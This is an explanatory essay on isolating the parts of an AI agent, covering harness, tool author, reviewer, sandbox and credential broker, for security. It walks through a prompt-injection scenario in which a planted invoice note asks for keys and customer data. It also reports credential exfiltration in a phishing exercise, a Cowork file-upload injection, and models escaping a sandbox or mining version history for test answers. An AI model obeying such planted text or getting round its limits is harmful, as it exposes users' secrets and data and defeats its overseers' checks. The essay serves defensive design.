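# Splitting an AI agent into isolated components: reasoning, tool authoring, review, embedding and credentials

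## What is separated, and from what threats

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until the task is done or it gives up. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar description, in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools repeatedly. A builder can put everything the agent needs into one program, or split the work among several programs and give each only the powers it needs. Splitting the work is a security measure, because an attacker who takes over one program gets only that program's powers and still has to get past the others.

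A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, sends it input, finds any request for an action in its output, passes the request on and returns the result as new input. The available actions are called tools, and each is a function with a name, typed inputs and an output. For example, a tool might take a date and return the invoices that fell due before it. Many tools reach an outside service, which requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves the caller's right to use an account. Most such credentials work for anyone who has a copy.

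A process is a running program with its own memory, open files and network ports, which the operating system keeps separate from those of other programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls a process an isolated execution environment for a given task. The hardware and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforce this separation. *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, relies on it to prevent one agent's crash from corrupting another's memory, and on the kernel to stop a process that exceeds its limits. A container is a process or group of processes to which the kernel makes only a restricted set of files, network connections and other processes visible.

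None of these boundaries depends on the meaning of a text, which matters because of prompt injection, where text in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or database record as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which parts carry authority. A builder cannot simply stop the agent from taking instructions from its input. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool.

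### An agent in a single process

Suppose a small company asks its agent to find overdue invoices in an accounting service and email the customers a reminder. Each invoice has a free-text note that customers can fill in, and an attacker has planted text in one of them. The text looks like a bookkeeping instruction to send the accounting key and the full customer list to an outside address for checking before any reminders go out.

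In the simplest design, one program runs the model, writes and executes whatever tools the task needs, and keeps passwords and keys in a file or in its own settings. If the agent follows an attacker's note, the attacker gets access to everything the program has. The agent can read a key and write a few lines of code to send it to the attacker, who can use it from another computer until somebody revokes it. The agent can also change invoices, if the key permits that, and send mail in the company's name. It can save the attacker's instruction in its stored notes, so that the instruction loads again at the next start.

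Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up steps. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

A planted invoice note should succeed less often than the attack in the exercise, where the instruction came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Models have become much better at ignoring instructions in fetched data. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of such attacks by the firm Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7, but 5 to 6% succeeded after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic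 check may deny unauthorised access 99% of the time and leave the remaining 1% open to exploitation. If the whole agent runs in a single process, one successful attack compromises everything at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured 98.3% attack success on a benchmark where proposed actions ran directly, with no separate component to check them.

Builders have rarely put boundaries inside the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it examined. Successive tools leave their results in the same model context, so a note planted by an attacker sits beside everything else when the model chooses its next action. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agent products and identified the classic security principles each one violated. Most involved a failure to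 control information flow, and several also violated the principle of least privilege, including a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin.

### Where the idea comes from

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the powers their job requires. It came out of work on Multics, an early time-sharing system. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles from that work in 1974, and he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial the next year. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a "protected subsystem": procedures and data in their own domain, which other programs can reach only through designated entry points. An agent's tool service should work in much the same way. The original rule applies to whole programs, but the *Secure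 Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* extends it to parts of a program, so that only the smallest part that needs a privilege has it.

Privilege separation puts that extension into practice. Its best-known use is in OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote computers. In the older design, one process with full administrator rights handled each connection, so a single programming error in handling network data could give an attacker control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An unprivileged child process handled all network traffic, including encryption and decompression. Until the user had logged in, it ran under an otherwise unused account and had access only to an empty directory. A small privileged parent, the monitor, kept the server's private key, access to the password database and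 the right to open terminals. When the child needed a signature, it sent the monitor a hash and got back the signature, so the key never left the monitor. The monitor accepted only the few requests valid at that stage of the login and shut down on any other. After the split, two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special privilege, and a login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. The split would also have limited the damage from several known flaws, including one in zlib, an outside compression library that an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have covered. Brumley and Song (2004) later built a tool that makes much the same division automatically after a programmer adds a few annotations.

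The paper also describes risks that remain despite the split. An attacker who controls the child can still waste the machine's resources, open local network connections and send malformed requests to the monitor. Once a user has logged in, the child has all of that user's ordinary privileges, because it needs them.

The comparison with OpenSSH is useful for agents but inexact in two ways. First, an attacker can control OpenSSH's child process only through a programming error, which a developer can fix. A model that follows a planted instruction is processing it the same way it processes all other text in its input. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads outside code while it runs, as a browser does with each page. They note that agents lack both of the things that make this tolerable in a browser: a reliable record of where an instruction came from, and a dependable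 sandbox (an execution environment with restricted files, network and system calls) to contain it. Second, the OpenSSH monitor had a short, fixed list of permitted requests, while an agent that can ask for new tools adds to its list as it works, after it has read untrusted text.

### The reference design

In April 2026 the developer walmsles presented *Tendril* on Hacker News. Tendril is an agent that starts with three tools and cannot execute code directly. To do anything new, it must first write a tool and register it for later sessions. walmsles tried this loop on five local models, and none passed. In reply, dd8601fn described a similar home assistant whose agent does not write the tools either. The comment is a few paragraphs long and covers nearly every component whose separation is worth discussing, so it can serve as a reference design.

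The agent in it has "like four tools":

- search, to look for a registered tool by description;
- request execution, to have a registered tool run with given inputs;
- request build, to ask for a tool that does not exist yet;
- request update, to ask for a change to one that does.

Other components do the rest. A tool service stores the registered tools, searches them and runs them. A build request goes to the author, a model that turns the request into a more general function and writes the code. The author also declares in a manifest which credentials and network addresses the function needs. A reviewer instructed to be adversarial reads the result and can send it back to the author up to three times. After a tool passes review, the tool service registers it, and an embedding step turns its description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that later searches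 can find it. An event bus carries messages between the components. The tool service stores the credentials in encrypted form and adds them to a tool only while the tool runs.

dd8601fn separates the parts in two different ways, and the comment does not apply both to every part. The agent, the author, the reviewer and the embedding step can each use a different model, local or remote. The agent, the tool service and the event bus each have a container of their own. dd8601fn does not say whether the author and the reviewer have one too. If they run inside the tool service's container, a different model is no barrier between a badly behaved author and the stored credentials. The comment also leaves open what happens after the third rejection.

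dd8601fn describes this as a personal project ("just meant for me") and reports no tests of it, against attackers or otherwise. The manifest lists the network addresses that a tool needs so that a sandbox could confine the tool to them, but dd8601fn has not built that sandbox yet, so nothing enforces the list. Another participant in the thread, esafak, objected to self-extension itself, arguing that an agent should not be able to develop the ability to tap its owner's bank account. How well the reference design meets this objection depends entirely on how good its reviewer is.

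*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, uses a pattern where no party both writes code and runs it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) instead divides agents by the data they receive. A persistent agent knows the user, and short-lived agents receive only the information their one task requires.

### The invoice request, component by component

In the reference design, the company's request would go roughly as follows.

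1. The user types the request, and the harness sends it to the model together with descriptions of the four tools.
2. The agent searches for a tool that lists overdue invoices. The embedding service turns the search phrase into a vector, and the tool service compares it with the vectors of the registered tools. It finds a tool that sends email and nothing for invoices.
3. The agent makes a build request, and the event bus carries it to the author.
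4. The author writes a function that takes a date and returns the unpaid invoices due before it. The manifest names the accounting service's address and an accounting key.
5. The reviewer reads the code and the manifest. Suppose the first version asks for a key that can also change invoices. The reviewer rejects it, the author switches to a read-only key, and the second version passes.
6. The tool service registers the tool, and the embedding service computes its vector.
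7. The agent requests execution with today's date. The tool service decrypts the key, supplies it to the tool, runs the tool and returns the invoices without the key.
8. The agent reads the invoices, the planted note among them.

If the agent ignores the note, it writes the reminders and requests the email tool once for each customer. If it follows the note, it has no key to send and cannot run code to look for one, so the half of the attack aimed at the key fails.

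The attacker may still get the agent to email out customer data. The agent has just read a list of customers with their addresses and debts, and the email tool accepts any recipient, so the tool service would treat a message to the attacker's address as valid. The agent could also request a new tool that exports customer records, and blocking it would then depend entirely on the reviewer. The separation therefore keeps the key from the attacker but doesn't prevent every use of it. The attacker can still act through registered tools, though only while the agent is running. A policy gate, ordinary code that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action before it runs, could stop the email by comparing the recipient with the customer's address on file. Egress control, a rule on which outside addresses a component may reach and with what requests, could keep an export tool from connecting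 to the attacker's server. dd8601fn's comment describes neither as a working part.

### Four threats

Anthropic sorts the risks to its own agents into three kinds: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. Compromised software dependencies deserve a separate category because they arrive as code, and a component that filters text will not catch them. Defenders already treat them as a distinct problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that most current agent defences either isolate the agent or audit its supply chain, meaning the add-ons and tool connectors that other people publish, while a smaller group limits what the agent is allowed to do.

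Separation protects least against a careless or malicious user. A clerk may paste in a prompt from a phishing email, as the Anthropic employee did, or ask the agent to send a reminder to all customers when only some are late. A departing employee may ask it to send the whole customer list to a private address. These requests come from people the system is meant to serve, and every component can work correctly while carrying them out. Limits that apply regardless of who is asking do help. For example, a key that never enters the agent's environment cannot be leaked through it.

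A misbehaving model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It reports that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In the invoice example, the read-only key might not cover last year's records, so the agent requests an update to another tool that has a broader key. No attacker is involved, and the request would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that request.

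The outside attacker can write a note on an invoice, but can also attack the software around the model by conventional means. Splitting the agent adds risk here, because every component and message format could contain a flaw. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used isolation software held, but a proxy that its own engineers had written failed. The tool service in dd8601fn's design is also custom code, and it guards all the credentials.

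A compromised dependency is a library that was tampered with before it reached the system. The author might import one to parse the dates on invoices, and neither the author nor the reviewer may notice, because the harmful code is inside the library. A library inside a tool runs on the privileged side of the split, unlike the faulty compression library in OpenSSH, which ended up on the unprivileged side. The tool service gives the running tool its credential, and unless something enforces the manifest's list of addresses, the library can send that credential to any server the attacker chooses.

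## The reasoning process: an agent that can only make requests

An agent chooses actions and carries them out, and these two jobs can run on separate machines. A builder can run the model and its harness on one machine and run code on another, with only a channel for requests between them. An attacker who controls the model's choices then has to work through that channel. The protection this gives depends on which requests the channel allows and what is at each end of it.

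### Managed Agents, call by call

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs long tasks for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, explains that the first version kept the harness, the session record and the code the model wrote in one container. This design was easy to build because the agent edited files directly and nobody had to design messages between services. But when a container failed, its session was lost. Engineers struggled to find the cause, since a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To investigate further, they had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data.

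The single container also gave generated code access to credentials, and an attacker who stole the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Limiting the tokens' permissions would have helped, but Anthropic argues that this relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

The current version has three parts: the harness, a sandbox that runs code and holds files, and the session, a log outside both. The harness can add entries to the log but cannot change old ones. Six calls connect the parts:

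- `provision({resources})` creates a sandbox from a standard recipe.
- `execute(name, input)` runs a named tool on an input and returns a string.
- `emitEvent(id, event)` adds an entry to the session log.
- `getEvents()` returns a chosen stretch of the log.
- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for an existing session.
- `getSession(id)` gives that harness the log.

Suppose the company runs its invoice task on this service, and the model sends a request to run a script that sorts invoices by due date. The harness logs the request, creates a sandbox if none exists, and calls `execute` with the tool's name and the script. The sandbox runs the script and returns the output as a string, which the harness logs and passes to the model. Neither the harness nor the sandbox holds the accounting key, because a proxy fetches it from a vault when a tool needs it.

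Since every result comes back as a string, the harness works the same way whether it is calling a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator, to use Anthropic's examples. Before the change, an agent could work on a customer's private systems only if the customer linked its network to Anthropic's or ran the harness itself. Now the customer can host just the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes one such arrangement, in which the loop runs on Anthropic's platform and the actions run in Cloudflare's sandboxes.

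Anthropic can also replace the harness without changing the other components. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context, the text a model can take in at once, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary. The log makes such changes less risky, because a harness that shortens the model's context deletes nothing from the log.

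### When a part fails

If a sandbox fails, the harness gets an error and passes it to the model as a failed tool call. If the model tries again, a new container starts from the recipe. The session survives, but the container's contents may not. Cloudflare warns users of its sandboxes that processes and local files disappear with the old container unless the application restores them. It advises them to store the command, its directory and any checkpoint, not just the process ID. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that Managed Agents saves a checkpoint of a container when its session goes idle. This checkpoint covers a pause, but a script that was halfway through the invoices when its container crashed would presumably have to start over.

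If a harness fails, `wake` starts another, `getSession` supplies the log, and work resumes from the last entry without needing anything from the old harness. According to Anthropic's *Reference* for the service, a session retries automatically after a temporary error and ends after an unrecoverable one.

The log can't always show whether a request was carried out, though. Suppose the harness calls the email tool to send the twelfth reminder and crashes before recording the result. The log then contains the request but not whether the customer got the email. If the next harness repeats the request, the customer may get two reminders. Dapr's *Agent Integrations* lists repeated tool calls among the problems a crash causes, and its remedy is to save a checkpoint at every model call and every tool call. This shortens the period in which a crash can cause a repeat, but the harness can still crash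 after the email is sent and before the checkpoint is saved. The usual fix is to give each reminder a unique identifier and have the email tool ignore any identifier it has already handled.

Starting a new harness after a crash also does not undo an attack, because the new harness loads the whole log, including the planted note if the agent has read it. Code in the single container might have been able to rewrite the log, but code in the sandbox has no direct way to do so. An investigator can therefore still find the entry where the note came in and read every request that followed.

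In a July 2026 blueprint, Red Hat, which sells a platform for running containers, compared two ways of running agents. Each agent's loop can run in its own sandboxed group of containers, or a shared harness service can run the loop for all of them. The shared service gives the operator one place to enforce rules and a single audit trail, and its clients never hold the credentials for tools. But it is a single point of failure, so one fault can affect every agent at once. It can also be unclear which agent made a request, unless the service passes along the caller's identity.

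### A remote shell and four requests

`execute` is a single call, but it isn't a narrow interface if one of the tools is a shell, a program that accepts any command the operating system can run. Managed Agents provides a shell along with tools for files. Martin Monperrus has tested how little a coding agent needs by building small experimental ones. One has only a shell, and it reads and edits files with Unix commands. Another has three tools that each connect to a remote computer, run a command there and return the output, and the model gets no sign that it isn't working locally. So it is easy to run the harness and the code on separate computers, but the agent can still do as much to the remote computer as a local agent could do to its own.

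The agent in the reference design has only its four requests: search, execution, build and update. If it follows the note planted in the invoice, it has different options from an agent with a shell:

| Attacker's aim | Remote shell | Four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the accounting key | Fails if the key stays outside the sandbox | Fails if the key stays in the tool service |
| Send the customer list to an outside server | One command, if the network rules allow the address | A build request for an export tool, which the reviewer must approve |
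| Email the list to the attacker | Works if the email tool accepts any recipient | Works if the email tool accepts any recipient |
| Look for other data | Read any file in the sandbox that the agent's account can open | Search the tool descriptions and run any registered tool with any valid input |
| Leave something for later sessions | A changed file, if the sandbox's files persist | A new or altered tool, if the reviewer accepts it |

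The four requests make the email easier to stop, though they do not stop it themselves. Each attempt arrives as a tool's name with typed inputs, which a policy gate can check easily. With a shell, the same action can be in the middle of a long script or in a file that the script downloads, so a checker would have to work out what the whole script does.

The weak point of the narrow design is that the agent can request new tools. Another of Monperrus's agents starts with a single tool, `create_tool`, which writes a Python function and adds it to the agent's own session. Asked to explore a software package and count its public functions, the agent built one tool to find the package, one to list a directory and one to count lines before starting the task itself. Monperrus concludes that an agent with this one tool can build any set of tools. Unlike his agent, the reference design has a reviewer,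 but if the reviewer approves everything, the agent can still do nearly anything it could do with a shell, only more slowly.

A company with settled needs could remove the build and update requests once its tools exist. The agent would then have a fixed list of permitted actions, as OpenSSH's monitor did. Managed Agents allows something similar through custom tools, where the agent's request goes out as an event and the customer's program does the work and returns the result. With a fixed list, though, the agent can't handle a task nobody foresaw, such as an accounting export in an unfamiliar format. An agent with a shell would probably write a script for it.

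In Red Hat's blueprint, a gateway checks each tool call against the agent's credentials and never reads the prompt, so a call to a forbidden tool fails however persuasive the injected text is. But Red Hat acknowledges that the gateway cannot stop misuse of a tool the agent is allowed to call, such as when an injected instruction sends data out through a permitted address.

### Claude Cowork: from inside the virtual machine to outside

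Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic had a security reason for keeping the harness and the generated code together in the first version. Cowork works in a folder that the user selects, and many users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on users' approval.

That version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which a program called a hypervisor isolates from the real computer (the host). Felix, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, wrote that this let the model write software on a computer other than the user's, with hard guarantees at the boundary. The virtual machine could access only the selected folder and a settings folder on the host, and credentials stayed in the host's password store.

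Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a careless approval from a user tired of being asked, can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork had no such process, so no component could exempt a command from the sandbox.

This was true of commands but not of everything the agent could reach. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* examined the product while the agent still ran in the virtual machine. The agent could ask for more folders, and the desktop application made them available once the user approved. In one session the agent asked five times. If the user had installed an extension, the agent could also control the user's Chrome browser on the host, with all its cookies and logins.

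Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine and onto the host, but left code execution inside. Previously, any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. With the harness on the host, Cowork can still respond to the user and help diagnose the failure. Anthropic judged the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

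Its own remark about Claude Code is a good test of that judgement. An outer process is dangerous if it can run commands outside the sandbox and the model can influence when it does. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a stricter rule for Cowork sessions on the user's device. All shell commands and generated code go to the virtual machine, and if it is down, they fail with the message "workspace unavailable" rather than running on the host. If the harness has no other way to run a command, an injected prompt can't make it run one on the host. Anthropic's reason therefore seems sound for generated code.

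It is weaker for everything else the agent does. According to the same overview, file reads and writes, web fetches and local tool servers run on the host, where a permission system in the application checks them. When the harness ran in the virtual machine, the hypervisor also confined its file tools, so a mistake in them could expose only the folders that the machine could access. A mistake in the application's checks could now expose any file the user can open. For example, Anthropic warns that if a program checks a path before it resolves symbolic links (files that point to other files), a link inside the permitted folder can lead outside it.

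The tool servers are probably the larger concession. Anthropic separately moved them out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and broke when the machine updated, and some needed to talk to other programs on the host. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* notes that these servers run with the same permissions as any other program on the computer. Anthropic gives no measurements for any of this, so "minimal" is its engineers' judgement, which is fair only for the code in the virtual machine.

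Cowork has since changed again, and sessions now run in the cloud by default. On individual plans, only tasks that started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run on it. In a cloud session, the harness and the generated code share one temporary sandbox, much like in the first version of Managed Agents. But the tokens for connected services never enter this sandbox, and the tokens it does hold expire within hours. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the network rules, and Anthropic saves the session and its files to the user's account. So a builder can protect long-lived secrets and saved work without separating the harness from the code, provided both are kept outside the sandbox. The harness has less protection, because any hostile code now runs beside it and might be able to interfere with it.

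### The choice of action

Running the agent's loop separately from the code it generates protects the session log and lets either part restart without the other. It also keeps credentials away from generated code, as long as the builder does not leave a copy in the sandbox. The separation does not affect which action the model chooses. Anthropic tells Cowork's users, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

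An attack that an outside party reported to Anthropic shows the difference. A file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs to reach in order to work. The sandbox worked as designed, and moving the harness across the sandbox boundary would not have helped, because the agent was allowed to use both the files and the address.

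Anthropic names two conditions for a successful injection: the agent can read content from outside the user's control, and it can take actions that could harm the user. Removing either one makes an attack much harder. The invoice agent can't easily give up either, because it has to read what customers wrote and email them.

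## Keeping credentials out of the agent

The invoice agent can do its job without holding the accounting key. A credential broker, a vault or proxy that adds a secret to an outgoing request, can hold the key and make the authenticated call for the agent. An attacker's note then can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never had it. How much protection this gives depends on who else can read the key and what the agent can do through the broker.

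### How agents leak credentials

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an agent sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, and the attack needed no software flaw. The credentials were in `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools usually keep them, and the agent had access to that file. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so a different prompt might succeed more or less often. Anthropic argues that its defences in the model had nothing unusual to catch, because the instruction came from the user, and that a human contractor would have sent the file too. Only the environment could have stopped the credentials from leaving, by keeping the file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the upload.

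Most leaks are more mundane. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a new ability. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the material the skill read. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

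They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless ones accounted for 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%, or 59% of all issues) exposed the secret in printed or logged output. A developer prints a token to check that a login works, then forgets to remove the line. On an ordinary server the token would end up in a log file, but an agent's harness captures printed output and puts it in the model's context, where anyone who can question or instruct the agent can ask for it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones.

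The true share of leaking skills could be higher, because the keyword search excluded about half the sample before anyone ran the skills. Leaks are also hard to clean up. Chen and colleagues found secrets written directly into the files of 107 skills. After developers removed these secrets, they remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

A secret spreads in a similar way inside a single agent system. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies of a key end up after a user pastes it into a prompt: the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Most of these are meant to store text for later retrieval. If the key never enters the model's context or the memory of the code the model runs, no copy reaches most of these places.

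### One call through a broker

A broker usually works with connectors. A connector is a stored record that links a service's address to the secret for that service. Products differ in the details, but in the invoice example an authenticated call would go roughly like this:

1. The agent requests execution of the overdue-invoice tool with today's date. The tool's manifest names the connector `accounting`, and no key appears in the request.
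2. The tool service runs the tool, which builds an ordinary web request to the accounting service and leaves out the authorisation header, the field where a key would normally go.
3. The request goes to the broker with a token that identifies the session. The broker checks that the company attached the accounting connector to this session.
4. The broker compares the request's destination with the address in the connector. If the request were going to the attacker's server, the broker would refuse it or send it without the key.
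5. The broker fetches the key from the vault, writes it into the header and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The accounting service returns the invoices. The broker passes them back and logs the connector, the destination and the outcome, but not the header.

The session token in step 3 is also a credential, but it works only with the broker. Anyone who stole it could make only the calls this session could make, and only from somewhere that can reach the broker.

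dd8601fn's reference design is weaker here, because its tool service gives the key to the tool while the tool runs. A forgotten debugging line like those Chen and colleagues found would return the key to the agent along with the invoices. With the broker described above, neither the agent nor the code that the agent asked for ever has the key.

### Who can still read the secret

Every arrangement leaves the secret readable somewhere. They differ mainly in whether that place also runs code that the agent wrote or requested.

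| Arrangement | What the agent's code has | Who could still read the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Key given to the tool while it runs | The key itself | The tool, its libraries and the tool service; the agent too, if the tool prints the key |
| Access built into a resource | A repository that can already pull and push | Whatever component adds the token; any code in the sandbox, if the token is in the repository's settings |
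| Vault behind a tool proxy | A tool to call, without its key | The vault, the proxy, their operators and the tool server that receives the token |
| Injection at the network boundary | A placeholder | The proxy, its operator and the destination service |
| Short-lived token per session | A temporary token, unless a proxy adds it | Any code in the sandbox until the token expires; the service that issues it |

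Anthropic's Managed Agents has built-in access to Git, the system programmers use to store and share versions of their code. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's access token to make a local copy and, in Anthropic's words, wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to send changes. The agent can then pull and push without handling the token. Anthropic's post does not say where the token is stored after that. Git can store a token in plain text as part of the remote's address, in a settings file that any code in the sandbox could read. But the post also says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, so Anthropic presumably uses a safer method.

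The product's current documentation, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, states that responses from the service omit the token and that a customer can replace it during a session, but not whether the token enters the container. *Managed Agents*, a set of developer notes on a third-party file host, states that the token never enters the container and that a proxy adds it to each request after the request leaves. The notes appear to be Anthropic's, but nothing on the host proves it.

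Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The Git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential for a proxy outside it. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, such as whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch, then adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub. Code that stole the limited credential would still have to pass the proxy's checks.

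For other services, Managed Agents keeps tokens in a vault behind a tool proxy, which uses the session to look up the right one. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that each token is tied to the address of one tool server, and that nobody can retrieve a stored secret through the API. The server does receive the token, so a customer who connects to a stranger's server gives the stranger that token. A vault also collects many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June 2024 the company disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored, and it advised them to replace their credentials.

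Many command-line programs can't use a tool proxy because they expect a key in an environment variable, a named value set outside the program. For these, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer injection at the network boundary. The variable contains a placeholder, which the program puts in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. A program that prints the variable, as many skills do, therefore exposes only the placeholder. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same method on Google's Gemini service, with the word "dummy" as the token.

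OpenAI's version has one list of server addresses the sandbox may contact and another of those to which the proxy may send the secret. For example, an invoice tool might need exchange rates from a public website that should never receive the accounting key.

A proxy can also leak the real key if it replaces placeholders anywhere in a request. Suppose the planted note asks the agent to copy the value of the key variable into a comment on the attacker's invoice. The agent writes the placeholder, which is harmless by itself, but the proxy would replace it with the real key before the comment reaches the accounting service, where the attacker could read it. Anthropic warns that the body of a request is more exposed than the headers, because the agent often assembles it from the material it is working on, and recommends limiting replacement to headers where possible. By default, the proxy replaces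 placeholders in both.

Injection fails for programs that use the key to compute a signature, as Amazon's cloud services require, because they would compute it from the placeholder and get the wrong result. Other services accept a long-lived secret at login and return a temporary token. The proxy protects the secret, but Anthropic notes that the returned token enters the sandbox unredacted. The Google Workspace skill would therefore still leak its tokens if it logged in inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises customers to log in to such services outside the sandbox and store the resulting token in the vault.

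A proxy that injects keys is itself a sensitive component, because it must decrypt each request and encrypt it again, and so can read the customers' details as well as the keys. An ordinary proxy only relays an encrypted tunnel and can't add anything to it, as Anthropic's guide to secure deployment explains. The computer that hosts Docker's sandboxes fetches and caches the secrets, so a program with enough rights on that computer could presumably read them.

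A short-lived token may still leak, but it is useful only for a limited time. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic says this token can be revoked separately from the user's own credentials. Code in the virtual machine could read it. Microsoft's *Security Overview* describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. A separate identity service issues a token for each tool call, a network proxy adds it to the request, and the system discards it when the call ends. The exception is an operation that the agent lacks permission to perform. If the user approves it, the agent acts with the user's own authority, and the token it uses stays on the approval record until the task ends.

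Expiry helps less against an automated attacker, which can do a lot with a token that lasts an hour. The company may have to revoke the token by hand. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential doesn't revoke the original with the provider or stop a running session.

### A vault tested by its makers

Kenney and colleagues also tested a broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. All five authors work at Corvic AI, which makes it. They ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They fixed the expected result of every probe beforehand, and all 16 security probes came out as expected.

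In the GitHub experiment, code that contained no key made a successful authenticated call. Across the two experiments, the code searched for a key in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of its own request, and found none. No key appeared in the responses from three websites that send back whatever they receive. A call to OpenAI's service, made while the GitHub connector was active, failed for lack of authentication, so the vault had not sent the GitHub key to the wrong place. The code also failed to reach the internal addresses where cloud providers issue credentials to their machines.

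The call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the request's URL. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues report the failure as a reminder that storing a key safely doesn't ensure that the connector works. The failure also makes the FRED experiment less informative, because finding no leaked key means most when another call proves that the vault was supplying one. Only the GitHub experiment included such a call.

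The product's makers ran sixteen probes of their own choosing on this one product. The probes searched the sandbox as ordinary code might, and a determined attacker would try more. The makers did not test what happens when an approved address redirects the request elsewhere, when an attacker controls the approved service, or when a token is being renewed. They also did not run a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault. The results make it plausible that code in this sandbox can't easily find the key, but they don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

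The paper also scores eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The scores are self-assessed, but the pattern is informative. A secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

### The confused deputy

That second score stays high because an agent can misuse a credential it never sees. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after an article by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had the right to write in a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same folder contained the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler destroyed the records. The user had no right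 to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler because it can send mail as the company and the attacker can't. If the agent follows the planted note and asks to email the customer list, its session is valid and the mail service is permitted, so every check in the call described earlier passes and the broker adds the mail credential. Kenney and colleagues make the same comparison for any agent that has broad authority and accepts instructions from an untrusted source.

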